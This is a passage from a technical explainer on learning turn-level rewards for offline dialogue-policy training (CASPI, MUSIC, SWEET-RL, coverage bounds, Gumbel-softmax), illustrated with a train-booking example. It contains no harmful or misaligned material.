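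The second step needs a model of how people respond. Hong and colleagues found that many language models, without further training, simulated users who were too agreeable and too formal, so the new dialogues went too well. They therefore fine-tuned their model on the logged conversations. The fine-tuned model still tended to simulate average users, so they trained another version on the 25% of dialogues with the lowest rewards and occasionally used it to simulate users who were harder to persuade.

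They tested the method on 1,017 conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to give up to $2 to a children's charity. The new dialogues increased the data to five times its original size. Fifteen people then talked to the trained agents, as did simulated users, half of whom were unfriendly or sceptical. These are the average donations for four of the agents:

| Training | Real users | Simulated users |
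|---|---|---|
| Imitating the best quarter of logged dialogues | $0.31 | $0.42 |
| Imitating the best quarter after adding regenerated dialogues | $0.35 | $0.51 |
| Reinforcement learning on dialogues written from scratch by GPT-3.5 | $0.52 | $0.64 |
| Reinforcement learning on logged and regenerated dialogues | $0.57 | $0.85 |

The advantage over dialogues written from scratch is clear with simulated users, where each agent had 400 conversations. With real users the advantage is five cents, and individual donations had a standard deviation of about 75 cents, so the study is too small to establish that regeneration helped. In the second row, adding regenerated dialogues but imitating only the best ones did much worse than reinforcement learning on the whole set. The researchers explain that agents trained only on successes become too optimistic, and either press an unwilling user too hard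 or fail to change their approach. Much of the new dialogues' value therefore seems to come from the failures among them.

Regeneration would fix the faults in the table of altered replies. If the clerk double-checks the day, the tourist in the regenerated conversation can confirm it and still get the tickets. But the tourist's reaction is now a prediction, and its accuracy depends on the evidence behind it. If no clerk in the log ever listed every train to Broxbourne, the model has to predict the tourist's response from other conversations. A wrong prediction is also harder to notice than an incoherent logged message, because the regenerated conversation reads smoothly.

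### Labels from programs, people and models

CASPI replaces a human judge with a program that computes the score M = Inform + Success + λ × BLEU. Each label then takes almost no effort, so it is practical to score a generated dialogue for every user after every epoch. The program needs a record of each user's goal, a database to check offers against, and a way to recognise which details a reply supplied. MultiWOZ has all of these because the goals were designed before the conversations took place, whereas an ordinary log of customer calls has no such list of goals.

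The score also misses faults that any person would notice. Ramachandran and colleagues describe two in their trained agents, especially those with little training data. "Greedy" agents book too early, as when one books a taxi before the user has given a destination or a departure time. "Cautious" agents give long replies full of details that nobody requested, some of which may count towards Success. Both behaviours make sense under M because it penalises neither.

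BLEU affects some labels much more than others. λ is meant to adjust for the range of BLEU scores that a system can achieve, but it changes the label only when at least one dialogue passes Inform or Success. Suppose two dialogues have BLEU scores of 20 and 10. If both pass Inform and Success and λ is 2, their scores are 240 and 220, and the label is 0.52. If both fail, their scores are 40 and 20, and the label is 0.67 whatever the value of λ. Half-trained models produce many failures, so some of the strongest labels in CASPI's data may reflect only how closely a failed dialogue copies the clerk's wording. Leaving out pairs in which both dialogues fail would avoid this.

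People can recognise a premature taxi booking, but their judgements are expensive. Two 13-turn conversations contain 52 messages in total, and the judge has to remember the first conversation while reading the second. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call human comparison of long conversations "prohibitively expensive" in *MUSIC*, but give no figures. Ramachandran and colleagues used human judgements for only 40 dialogues.

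Human labels don't solve the problem of the logged user, either. A person who reads a generated dialogue can tell that a long list of trains is unhelpful, but still sees the tourist calmly reply with a day. They may also blame the system for a conversation that makes no sense only because the user's messages come from a different dialogue.

A language model can judge far more dialogues than people can, and it needs no hand-written scoring rule. Hong and colleagues include scored examples in the instructions so that the judge uses the same scale as the log. They warn that this may not work when the log records only success or failure, because the model may then need extra training to produce useful rewards. Model judges can also favour whichever conversation they read first, so Li and colleagues have the judge assess each pair in both orders and average the results. This corrects for order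 but not for other biases, such as a bias towards text written by the same model.

A developer can avoid using a judge by deliberately corrupting one dialogue in a pair. The label is then known in advance, provided the corruption makes that dialogue worse.

### Pairs that differ in more than the last turn

Many public preference datasets contain conversations but provide little information about most of their turns. People usually compare two replies to the same conversation so far, which is quick and cheap, so the two dialogues in a pair are identical until the last reply. Li and colleagues report that widely used datasets consist mostly of such pairs and single-turn pairs.

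Shared turns are a serious limitation when learning a per-turn reward, because their rewards cancel out under the exponential link when two dialogues are compared. If every pair of train-booking dialogues differed only in the goodbye, the network would learn which goodbyes people prefer but nothing about the value of asking for the day of travel.

MUSIC (multi-step instruction contrast) creates pairs that differ over several turns. It takes a conversation from an existing dataset, cuts it off after a randomly chosen turn, and continues it in two branches. In each branch, one language model plays the user and another plays the assistant for up to five turns. In the better branch, the assistant answers the user normally. In the worse branch, the assistant is instructed to invent a request related to but different from the user's, and to answer that one well. Only the answer goes into the conversation,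 and the simulated user responds to it.

The bad replies are therefore fluent and informative, but they answer the wrong question. A reward model can't identify them by poor grammar or short length, so it has to check each reply against what the user wanted. For example, in a train booking, the tourist might ask for trains to Broxbourne after nine and get a good answer about trains to Cambridge. The method can fail to make a reply worse, though. If the invented request is for trains after ten, the answer may satisfy the original request too, but MUSIC would still label it as worse.

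Li and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro for both roles and produced about 31,000 pairs. They added these to about 73,000 pairs from the Skywork preference dataset and trained a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The baseline was a second model trained only on the Skywork pairs.

To compare the two, they started conversations from 1,000 prompts and had each reward model choose the best of two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns. Gemini 1.5 Pro then judged the finished conversations and consistently preferred those guided by the MUSIC-trained model, with an advantage that generally grew with the number of candidates. On RewardBench, a test of mainly single-turn comparisons, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.2%. Most of the gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 78.6% to 82.5%.

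Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the MUSIC pairs, simulated the user in the multi-turn test and judged that test, so the RewardBench result is the more independent of the two. A reward model trained on Gemini's conversations may only have learned Gemini's preferences. Li and colleagues acknowledge that both the data and the main test rely on language models, and suggest human judgements as a check.

MUSIC's reward model gives a single score to a whole conversation, so the study doesn't show that such pairs produce good per-turn rewards. The same pairs could train a network that sums its scores over turns, but they aren't ideal because every new reply in the worse branch is bad. A comparison therefore shows that five bad replies together are worse than five good ones, but not how much each reply contributes. Making replies worse at randomly chosen turns in each conversation would provide better evidence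 about individual turns.

### What the log has to cover

*On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2024) gives a condition for when a log contains enough contrast to judge single replies, assuming each reply's reward is a weighted sum of its known features. The difference in features between any two replies in the same situation must be a combination of differences between replies that judges have compared. Suppose judges have compared asking for the day with listing every train, and listing every train with guessing the day. Adding the two differences gives the difference between asking and guessing, even though nobody compared them directly. But if an apology has features that appear in none of the compared differences, the comparisons don't determine its reward relative to the other replies. Chen and Tan prove that when the condition fails,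 no algorithm can be sure of finding the best replies, even with unlimited comparisons of the same kind.

For whole dialogues, the usual measure of coverage compares how often the new policy and the behaviour policy do the same thing:

C(π) = max over t, s, a of dₜ^π(s, a) / dₜ^μ(s, a)

Here dₜ^π(s, a) is the probability that the new policy π reaches situation s at turn t and gives reply a, and dₜ^μ(s, a) is the same probability for the behaviour policy μ. The largest ratio anywhere in the dialogue determines C. Suppose after the tourist's first message, 75% of clerks ask for the day, 24% guess it and 1% list every train. At this turn, a policy that always asks has a ratio of 1.33, and one that always lists every train has a ratio of 100. If a policy gives a reply that no clerk gave, C is infinite and the log can't support any guarantee about that policy.

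Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, use this measure to work out the cost of having one label per dialogue instead of one per turn. The label is a noisy score whose average equals the dialogue's total reward. They prove that an algorithm can come within ε of the best policy π* using a number of dialogues on the order of

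H⁴ × C(π*) / ε²

where H is the number of turns and each turn's reward is between 0 and 1. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on the H⁴/ε² part in general. The corresponding lower limit with a reward label for every turn is H³/ε², so replacing the turn labels with one total costs about one extra factor of H. For a 13-turn dialogue, that means roughly 13 times as much data.

That is encouraging for reward learning, since a single label per dialogue could have been far less informative. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) had already proved that, with adequate coverage, the extra data needed grows only polynomially with the number of turns. It concludes that when training on outcomes does worse in practice, the likely cause is the algorithm rather than a lack of information in the labels.

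Ren and Xie extend their result to pairwise preferences with the exponential link. The dependence on H and C stays the same, but the bound gains constants that depend on the preference model and can be large. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023), the number of comparisons in the bound grows with κ², where κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into probabilities. If total rewards range from 0 to 4, κ is about 57. If they range from 0 to 13, it is about 442,000. When one dialogue is far better than the other, judges almost always choose it, so their choices give little information about how much better it is. The κ² growth is a worst case, and CASPI's computed labels avoid it.

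### Habits that run through a whole dialogue

Learning from preferences can fail even when the log covers every reply. Zhan and colleagues prove that this can happen even if C is small and the true reward is a sum over turns. For example, suppose clerks reply twice in each dialogue, and each reply can be brief or thorough. Half the clerks are brief both times, the other half are thorough both times, and the recorded situation at turn 2 doesn't include the first reply. Each reply makes up half the log at its turn, so C is at most 2 for any policy. But the comparisons only set brief-brief against thorough-thorough, so they can't reveal whether a brief reply followed by a thorough one would be best.

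Coverage of whole dialogues would rule this out, but it is much harder to achieve. Zhan and colleagues show that when the largest ratio for single turns is C, the ratio for a complete dialogue of H turns can be as high as Cᴴ. With C = 2 and H = 13, that is 8,192.

Ren and Xie's more favourable result assumes that both dialogues in a pair come from one behaviour policy, which chooses each reply from the current situation alone. If such a policy gave brief replies half the time and thorough ones otherwise, a brief reply followed by a thorough one would make up a quarter of the log. Zhan and colleagues, by contrast, allow the two dialogues to come from different sources, and their measure of coverage applies to only one of them.

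Real dialogue logs may not meet the more favourable assumption. The crowd workers who produced MultiWOZ had personal habits, and a worker who is thorough at one turn is probably thorough at the next. CASPI's generated dialogues have the same problem, since a model in its first epoch does badly at almost every turn and a model in its last epoch does well at most of them. Comparing their dialogues shows which model is better but not which replies made its dialogue better.

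CASPI could reduce this problem with little extra work. Because the user's messages don't change, a program could assemble a dialogue from replies that the model gave at different epochs, such as an early reply at turn 1 and late replies at turns 2 to 4. The user's messages would be no less realistic than before, and the dialogues would vary one turn at a time.

### When success requires every turn

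The guarantees so far assume that a dialogue's value is a sum over its turns. Ren and Xie also study an all-or-nothing outcome, where the dialogue succeeds only if every turn does. They prove that the number of dialogues needed for learning can then double with each additional turn, even when C is at most 2 and the effects of each reply are completely predictable.

Suppose each turn allows two replies, only one of them is right, and the log comes from clerks who choose at random. Every right reply appears in half the dialogues at its turn, so single turns are well covered. But dialogues without mistakes become very rare as length increases, and all the others get the same failure label, whether the clerk made one mistake or 13. Their bound implies that to guarantee an expected success rate within 12.5 percentage points of the best possible, a learner needs more than 2,048 dialogues if each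 has 13 turns, and more than 268 million if each has 30.

A more informative label can remove this difficulty. If the judge instead reports how many turns went well, the value is again a sum, and the amount of data needed again grows as a power of H. CASPI's softer version of Success is a step in this direction because it gives partial credit. Ren and Xie identify other ways of combining turn rewards that remain learnable, provided that different turn rewards lead to noticeably different outcomes.

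The all-or-nothing case is also much easier than this worst case when the clerks are competent. If each reply is right 95% of the time, about 51% of 13-turn dialogues succeed, and most of the failures contain only one or two mistakes. A policy that copies the most common reply in each situation would then be right at every turn without any reward. Learning a reward is most useful between these extremes, when the log contains enough successes to learn from but the most common reply is sometimes wrong.

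## What the reward model must know about each turn

A reward function can give two turns different rewards only if their inputs differ. The reward networks in Ramachandran and colleagues' CASPI and in Feng and colleagues' work take only the user's goal, the belief state and the system's reply. CASPI's network can take the reply as text or as dialogue acts. Feng and colleagues leave out the dialogue history to make the reward easier to learn. Neither network takes the user's latest message as input.

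Leaving the user's message out of the reward model's input matters when the message changes what a good reply would be. Suppose the clerk has offered a train, and one tourist accepts it while another asks what it costs. Neither message adds anything to the belief state, so a reply that books the train gets the same reward in both conversations. Better labels alone would therefore not stop CASPI's "greedy" agents from booking before the user agrees.

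Both teams also replace specific values in the replies, such as train numbers and times, with placeholders, so a reply doesn't show whether the train leaves at a suitable time. A program later fills the placeholders using the belief state and the database, so the best sign of a wrong offer is a mismatch between the belief state and the goal. If the goal is to travel on Sunday but the belief state contains Monday, the system will probably offer a train on the wrong day.

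### A goal that the policy never receives

Although the policy can't see the goal, the reward model can use it, because developers need that model only during training.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how much such hidden information helps in *SWEET-RL*. They trained an agent, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write Python functions with a simulated colleague, who answered its questions by consulting a reference solution. They also trained a second model to score each turn, using pairs of logged conversations about the same task, one more successful than the other. This scoring model received the reference solution, but the agent did not. The agent passed every test on 40.4% of tasks. When the scoring model did not receive the solution, the figure fell to 31.2%, below the 34.4% from training the agent directly on whole conversations without turn scores.

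A reward model that uses hidden information can also reward lucky guesses, as when the clerk guesses Sunday before the tourist has named a day. Suppose a correct guess earns the offer's reward of 0.1298, a wrong one earns nothing, and all seven days are equally likely. Guessing is then worth 0.0185 on average, and asking is worth 0.0614. A policy that can't see the goal can't tell which guesses will be right, so with enough data it learns to ask. If a small log contains only a few guesses and most were right, the policy may learn to guess.

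### From three inputs to one number

CASPI processes each input with its own bidirectional LSTM, a small network that reads a sequence in both directions and condenses it into a list of numbers. Further layers combine the three lists, and the sigmoid keeps the turn's reward between 0 and 1. Each LSTM's memory covers only the words of one input at one turn, and nothing carries over to the next turn.

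Feng and colleagues join the three inputs into one text and pass it through the encoder of BART-base, a language model pretrained to restore damaged text. Two more layers and a sigmoid produce the reward. This network can compare the words of the reply and the goal directly, whereas CASPI's condenses the reply and the goal separately before comparing them. Both the network and the loss differ in the main comparison with CASPI, so it doesn't show how much the larger network contributes.

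### Rewards that cannot be negative

Because of the sigmoid, even the worst reply adds a little to the total, so it can't cancel what earlier replies earned. Under the scoring rules, however, a later reply can do this. Inform depends on the last train offered, so if the clerk books the right train and then, instead of saying goodbye, offers another that leaves before nine, the combined score falls from 120 to 20, assuming a BLEU of 20.

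The two dialogues share their first three replies, whose learned rewards total 0.4207. Under the identity link, the good dialogue's total should be six times the bad one's. If the goodbye keeps its reward of 0.0249, the bad offer needs a reward of about −0.35. Without negative rewards, the network can match the scores only if the goodbye's reward is at least five times the total for the three shared replies. A reward that large would give absurd results for other dialogues.

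The exponential link can't match the scores either. Two totals that differ only in one turn's reward can be at most 1 apart, so the predicted probability can't exceed 0.73, but the label is 0.86. Negative rewards or a wider range would solve this, but the identity link needs positive totals.

Newer work on agents can assign negative credit to a single turn. Tao and colleagues give one turn a credit of −3.41 because the agent searched a web page for a single word and took its absence as proof that nothing matched. In another failed attempt, the credits for eight turns range from +2.00 to −3.48, which makes it easy to tell useful steps from damaging ones.

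Positive rewards also favour longer dialogues. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) represents each dialogue by the average of its turn rewards, which removes this advantage but can penalise necessary steps. In the train booking, the question about the day lowers the average from 0.128 to 0.111.

### Three requests and two answers

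Suppose a user wants a restaurant's phone number, postcode and address, and asks for them in three separate turns. The system recommends a suitable restaurant and supplies the first two details but not the address. With a BLEU of 20, these are the combined scores under CASPI's all-or-nothing (hard) and fractional (soft) versions of Success:

| Details supplied | Hard Success | Soft Success |
|---|---|---|
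| None | 70 | 70 |
| One | 70 | 86.7 |
| Two | 70 | 103.3 |
| All three | 120 | 120 |

The reply with the phone number is worth 50 points under hard Success if the system also supplies the other two details, and nothing if it doesn't. Under soft Success, it is worth 16.7 points whatever happens next.

When the program compares this dialogue with one that supplies no details, the label is 0.50 (a tie) under hard Success and 0.60 under soft Success. With soft Success, the network can therefore learn from the two answers the user received.

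However, soft Success changes which behaviour scores best. A system that always supplies two of three details averages 103.3 under soft Success, while one that supplies all three half the time and none otherwise averages 95. Under hard Success, the averages are 70 and 95, reversing the order. A user who needs all three details would agree with the hard Success ranking. Soft Success also leaves Inform as all or nothing, so a dialogue about several domains still has the original problem.

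The evidence that soft Success produces better systems is mixed. These are the combined scores for CASPI with MinTL, a dialogue system based on BART, trained on different shares of the data:

| Training data | Hard Success | Soft Success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| 10% | 100.1 | 91.3 |
| 20% | 102.4 | 99.1 |
| 100% | 106.8 | 108.1 |

With soft Success, the score falls when the data doubles from 5% to 10%, which suggests that the results are noisy. Soft Success is easier to divide among turns, but this table doesn't establish that it trains a better policy.

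### Rewards that remember earlier turns

The belief state leaves out what the system has already said, so if the system gives the same phone number twice, CASPI's network may reward both replies equally, although the second adds nothing. A reward that depends only on the current situation and action is called Markovian. A reward that also depends on earlier turns could account for the repetition.

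It could also reproduce hard Success exactly by giving all 50 points to the reply that supplies the last missing detail. But the phone number and the postcode would then get none of those points, even though the user needed them just as much. A network that remembers the whole dialogue could put the entire score on the goodbye. Its totals would fit every comparison, but it would have learned only to predict the outcome. CASPI's network has no memory, so it gives the same goodbye the same reward after a success or a failure, and it has to fit the comparisons using differences in the earlier turns.

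Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, tested whether models with memory find the right steps. In one of their simulated tasks, an agent has to collect a key before a treasure is worth anything, but the recorded state contains only the agent's position. The models learned from total scores, not comparisons, and the researchers knew the true reward of every step. The average squared errors were:

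| Model | Error on the total | Error on single steps |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| Memory, trained to output only the total | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| Memory, trained to output step rewards that add up to the total | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The second model predicted totals best but was almost as bad as the memoryless model at rewarding single steps. Its reward for each step was the change in its predicted total after that step. Its error on single steps varied widely between runs, but it had the same weakness in a more complex task. A model with memory can therefore assign credit well if it produces a reward at every step during training. In dialogue, nobody knows the true rewards, so a developer can't calculate the values in the second column.

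*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) learns history-dependent rewards from human comparisons of logged robot movements. Its network computes a reward for each step from everything up to that step, then weights that reward by an importance based on the whole segment. The weighted sum enters the exponential preference model. In four maze tasks, policies trained on these rewards scored 49.4 on average, compared with 20.2 for a Markovian reward and 58.8 for the true reward.

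Memory alone doesn't explain the gain. An LSTM reward that also used information from earlier steps scored only 24.3 in the mazes and did worse than the Markovian reward in robot-arm tasks. The weights, the transformer architecture, or both must have helped.

Kim and colleagues found that the weights rose sharply at critical events, such as when the agent turned towards the goal or fell. But they trained the policy on the rewards alone. Suppose two dialogue turns have rewards of 1.0 and 0.2 and weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The second turn contributes more to the predicted preference, 0.18 against 0.10, but the policy would receive five times as much reward for the first. For per-turn credit in dialogue, the product of reward and weight would be the more natural quantity, though it can be computed only once the dialogue is complete.

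Learning from human judgments may also require a richer reward model than learning from a scoring program. Kim and colleagues compared their human labels with labels from a program that summed the true rewards. The two often disagreed because the program ignored context such as the robot's heading. On some easier tasks, the simpler reward models did better with the program's labels than with the human ones. A network that works with CASPI's computed score could therefore fail with human labels.

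A more limited form of memory is an automaton, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. Eight states are enough to record which of the three requested details the system has supplied. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) learns automata of this kind from noisy rewards, while *RLAF* (Alinejad, 2025) uses a given automaton to generate preferences between trajectories and learns a reward from them. In a dialogue system, adding the automaton's state to the reward network's inputs would let the network recognise a repeated phone number without seeing the whole conversation, but someone would have to decide which events to record.

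### Acts, replies and tokens

A reward based on dialogue acts treats all replies with the same acts alike, so the network sees many examples of each kind. But BLEU depends on wording, which the acts leave out. If two replies confirm the same booking in different words, any difference in their BLEU scores is noise to this network. A network that scores the text can use the wording, but it has to learn that many different sentences serve the same purpose. Ramachandran and colleagues report act-based rewards for the full data and text-based rewards for smaller fractions of it, so their results don't show which kind is better.

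Language models write replies as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a reward model can produce a score after each one. Standard training uses only the score at the last token. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained this way may give arbitrary scores to unfinished text. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of single replies. It picked the better reply 92.6% of the time when it scored complete replies, but 51.1% of the time when it scored only the first half of each, barely better than guessing.

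One way to get turn rewards from a model that scores whole conversations, such as the one Li and colleagues trained, is to score the conversation after each reply and take the differences. For the train booking, this gives four numbers that add up to the final score. They would add up even if the intermediate scores were random, so the correct total is no evidence that each reply received the right credit.

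Nikulkov's remedy adds two terms to the usual loss. One penalizes differences between each intermediate score and the final score, and the other penalizes differences between neighbouring scores. Accuracy on half-finished replies rose to 84.7% for the Llama model and to 88.9% for the largest model tested, with little change on complete replies. When a list of Fibonacci numbers contained 10 in place of 8, the score dropped sharply at the mistake and partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed.

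*From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) instead trains directly on unfinished replies. It gives less weight to pairs where the better reply is hard to identify, which are usually the shortest ones. In a dialogue, the same rule would give the least weight to early turns, such as the question about the day.

Even accurate intermediate scores estimate the final outcome given what usually comes next, as Nikulkov points out, so they don't measure a turn's own quality. If the clerks in a log usually correct a wrong day before booking, the mistake barely lowers the expected outcome, and the correction barely raises it. The same reply would need a different score under a weaker policy that fails to correct the mistake. The user's messages also change the expected outcome, so the score just before a reply has to be subtracted from the score just after it. Otherwise, the system gets credit for what the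 user said.

Other reward models score one reply in the context of the conversation so far. *PRMB* (2026) tests them on long counselling dialogues. One 20-billion-parameter model chose the better of two replies 81% of the time but picked the best from a larger set only 58% of the time. Such scores can rank replies to the same message, but scores from different turns of a dialogue are not on a common scale.

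When a turn's score is built from its tokens, the turn's length can also affect the score. SWEET-RL takes the log ratio of each token's probability under the trained scoring model to its probability under the original model, and averages these log ratios over the turn. When Zhou and colleagues summed them instead, the agent's replies became shorter and shorter, and its success rate fell from 40.4% to 3.6%.

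## Training a dialogue policy on the learned reward without new conversations

A trained reward network needs only a small change to ordinary training on the log. Behaviour cloning gives every logged turn equal weight, but Ramachandran and colleagues propose weighting each turn by its learned reward:

L = −Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, g) log π(aₜ | hₜ)

In the train booking, each reply's weight is its share of the total reward. The confirmed booking gets 52% and the goodbye 6%, while plain imitation would give each 25%. The policy still trains on the same conversations, so a developer can add these weights to almost any dialogue system that learns by imitation.

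### Re-weighting recorded replies

The weights matter most when clerks responded differently to similar situations. Suppose that after the tourist's first message, 75% of clerks ask for the day and 25% guess it. The average learned reward is 0.06 for asking and 0.02 for guessing. A policy that copies the log will ask 75% of the time. Weighted training multiplies each reply's frequency by its reward, which gives 0.045 for asking and 0.005 for guessing, so the policy will ask 90% of the time.

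If a situation occurs only once in the log, the model has only one recorded reply to learn from. A model flexible enough to fit the log perfectly would learn that reply whether its weight was 0.2295 or 0.0249. The weights still have some effect, because the model uses the same parameters for every turn and developers usually stop training before the fit is perfect.

CASPI's rewards are all positive, so training pushes the policy towards every recorded reply, even bad ones such as a confirmation for the wrong day, though a low reward makes the push weaker.

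Weighted training uses only the scores of replies in the log, so a reply that no clerk gave gets no direct credit, even if the reward network would score it highly. If no clerk ever asked for the day and the number of travellers in one question, for example, the policy may still produce that question by generalising from clerks who asked for the two separately, but the question's own reward won't affect whether it does.

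### CASPI's full objective

CASPI's complete training loss has two terms:

L = α L_sto + (1 − α) L_det

L_sto = −E[ (π(a | b) / μ(a | b)) × Q(b, a) ], subject to D_KL(μ ‖ π) ≤ η

L_det = −E[ G(τ, t) log π(a | o) ]

Here μ is the behaviour policy, b is the belief state, and o is the full observation, which adds the user's latest message and the system's previous reply. Q(b, a) is the learned reward expected from reply a onward if the clerks handle the rest of the dialogue. G(τ, t) is the discounted sum of learned rewards from turn t to the end. α balances the terms, which Ramachandran and colleagues added without weighting them in their 2021 version.

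The ratio in L_sto is an importance weight, which corrects for how often clerks gave each reply. If 1% of clerks list every train and the new policy does so 10% of the time, each recorded list counts ten times. This gives rare replies a lot of influence, so if the log contains only three such lists and two happen to come from easy dialogues, those two could skew the policy.

To calculate the ratio, CASPI has to estimate μ, the probability that a clerk would give each reply. Complete conversations almost never repeat, so the log usually contains only one reply to each, which is too few to estimate how often clerks would choose each reply. Belief states do repeat, and Ramachandran and colleagues show that clerks respond to the same one with many different dialogue acts, so CASPI estimates μ from the belief state alone.

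However, the belief state is the same whether a tourist accepts a train or asks its price, so L_sto treats booking the train and stating the price as alternative replies to the same situation. L_det compensates by using the full observation. The policy network processes each turn twice, once with only the belief state and once with the full observation.

L_det also weights each turn by its return, G, and not by its own reward. In the train booking, this changes the weights considerably:

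| Turn | Plain copying | Own reward | Return, γ = 0.9 | Return, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: asks for the day | 25% | 14% | 38% | 40% |
| 2: offers a train | 25% | 29% | 35% | 35% |
| 3: confirms the booking | 25% | 52% | 25% | 23% |
| 4: says goodbye | 25% | 6% | 2% | 2% |

The question about the day now gets the largest weight because it is in the first turn. When all rewards are positive and γ is 1, the first turn always gets the largest weight, whatever the clerk does in it. That seems fair in this dialogue, since the booking depends on the question. Returns are better suited to comparing two replies to the same message, because each reply's return includes what followed it.

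Ramachandran and colleagues define the weight as a turn's own reward in one equation and as its return in another, and they don't report the value of γ. Feng and colleagues describe CASPI as using the turn's own reward. The widely quoted description of CASPI, in which the booking counts most and the goodbye least, is accurate only if the weight is the turn's own reward.

### Testing the safety claim

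The "safe" in CASPI's name refers to this condition:

Pr(V(π) ≥ V(μ) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ

V is the expected total reward of a policy. With δ = 0.05, for example, the condition requires at least a 95% chance that the new policy does at most ζ worse than the clerks. To meet this condition, Ramachandran and colleagues adapt trust region policy optimisation, a 2015 online learning method that collects new data and limits how far each update can move the policy from the previous version. CASPI instead limits the policy's total distance from the clerks' policy.

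They don't report values for δ, ζ or η, or calculate a bound for any system they trained. Even if they had, V would still measure the learned reward, so a policy that books taxis before the user has named a destination could satisfy the condition if the reward network gives such bookings high rewards.

CASPI also applies the limit to the replies that the policy would choose from the belief state alone, but the finished system chooses replies from the full observation. The same network produces both sets of probabilities, so restricting one probably restricts the other, but the proof behind the original method doesn't cover this case.

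The guarantee has no basis in CASPI's best-scoring system, which is built on MinTL. Ramachandran and colleagues applied their method to two existing dialogue systems, DAMD and MinTL. DAMD predicts dialogue acts, and its version uses both terms of the loss. MinTL writes replies without predicting acts, so its version uses only L_det and has no importance weights, no estimate of the clerks' behaviour and no limit on divergence.

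L_det does have a weaker guarantee when data is unlimited, the policy is perfectly flexible and returns are positive. Under these conditions, weighting recorded replies by their expected returns can't lower the average learned reward, because replies with above-average returns always become more likely. In the earlier example, the average is 0.05 when 75% of replies ask for the day and 0.056 when 90% do. A real log has few examples of most situations, so this result explains why weighted imitation tends to be cautious but doesn't guarantee that it is safe.

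### Sending the reward's gradient through new replies

Feng and colleagues use the reward network to score replies that aren't in the log. The policy generates a reply at a logged point in a conversation, the reward network scores it, and training adjusts the policy to raise the score. The score doesn't depend on the user's next message, so no new conversations are needed.

The standard way to train the policy on the learned reward is REINFORCE, which samples a reply and raises its probability in proportion to its reward. Its updates are correct on average but vary greatly from sample to sample, especially when the policy chooses each token from a vocabulary of more than 30,000.

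Feng and colleagues instead use the Gumbel-softmax trick. It adds random noise to the policy's score for each possible token and turns the results into proportions:

fᵢ = exp((lᵢ + εᵢ) / λ) / Σⱼ exp((lⱼ + εⱼ) / λ)

Here lᵢ is the policy's score for token i, εᵢ is the noise, and λ is a temperature, which they set to 1. Suppose the policy gives "book" a probability of 0.6, "check" 0.3 and "wait" 0.1, and the noise is 0.2, 1.0 and −0.5. The proportions are then 0.455, 0.507 and 0.038. Ordinary sampling would pick only "check", but the trick passes all three proportions to the reward network. A small change in the policy's scores therefore causes a small change in the reward, so training can backpropagate the reward's gradient through the reply to the policy.

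This is why their reward network takes the text of replies as input rather than dialogue acts. However, the network has to score blends of words that never occur in a real sentence, and those scores may be misleading. A lower temperature would bring the blends closer to single words but make the updates less stable.

On a toy problem with 30 options worth between 0.501 and 0.533, REINFORCE settled on a poor solution, while the Gumbel-softmax version found the best option. The variance of REINFORCE's updates started at about 0.01, compared with about 0.000001 for Gumbel-softmax. However, the test used the plainest form of REINFORCE, which doesn't subtract the average reward before each update. This common remedy would probably have narrowed the gap, because all the options share a constant reward of 0.5.

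The complete loss for writing replies adds a pull towards the log:

L = −α E[R(o, f, g)] − E[R(o, a, g) log π(a | h)]

Here f is the policy's blended reply in the first part, and a is the clerk's reply in the second. With α = 0, this is reward-weighted imitation, which becomes plain imitation if every reward is 1. Feng and colleagues used α = 0.1 for their main results.

Weighting the pull by reward makes it weakest where the clerk's reply has a low reward. This is sensible when the reply is a mistake, but it also leaves the policy freer to depart from harmless replies such as goodbyes. In the train booking, the user's last message adds nothing to the belief state, so CASPI's reward network would give a second confirmation at turn 4 the same reward as the first, 0.2295, compared with 0.0249 for the goodbye. If the policy had only these two replies, minimising the loss would make it always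 say goodbye at α = 0.1, but confirm the booking again about 76% of the time at α = 0.5.

Feng and colleagues found no sign of such a collapse. Task completion and BLEU changed little as they varied α, and the best combined score came at α = 0.5. Their reward network may assign a lower reward to a repeated confirmation than CASPI's does, and they also stopped training when validation results stopped improving.

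### What a zero discount assumes

Feng and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0 when training the policy, so each reply gets credit only for its own learned reward. A higher γ would require a second network to estimate future rewards, which they found made training less stable and increased the compute needed.

With γ = 0, training credits the question about the day only with its own learned reward of 0.0614, not with the booking's reward two turns later. A zero discount therefore assumes that a turn's learned reward already includes the value of its later consequences, as an advantage would. But comparisons of whole dialogues can't determine which turn's reward includes that value. Moving 0.1 of reward from the offer to the question, for example, would fit the comparisons equally well, yet it would raise the question's share of the training weight from 14% to 36% and cut the offer's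 from 29% to 7%.

The assumption does less harm on MultiWOZ than it would with real users, because the logged user's messages are fixed and few consequences are delayed. In a real conversation, asking the user for the day is useful almost entirely because of what happens later.

### Rewards outside the log

Even small errors in the reward model can mislead a policy that chooses among many unrecorded replies. Suppose 100 such replies are each worth 0.05, and the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 100 scores will average about 0.18, so the policy will choose that reply over a better recorded one that the model correctly scores at 0.13.

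An offline learner can't correct such errors by trying the replies. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) add that methods for estimating future rewards can base one mistaken estimate on another.

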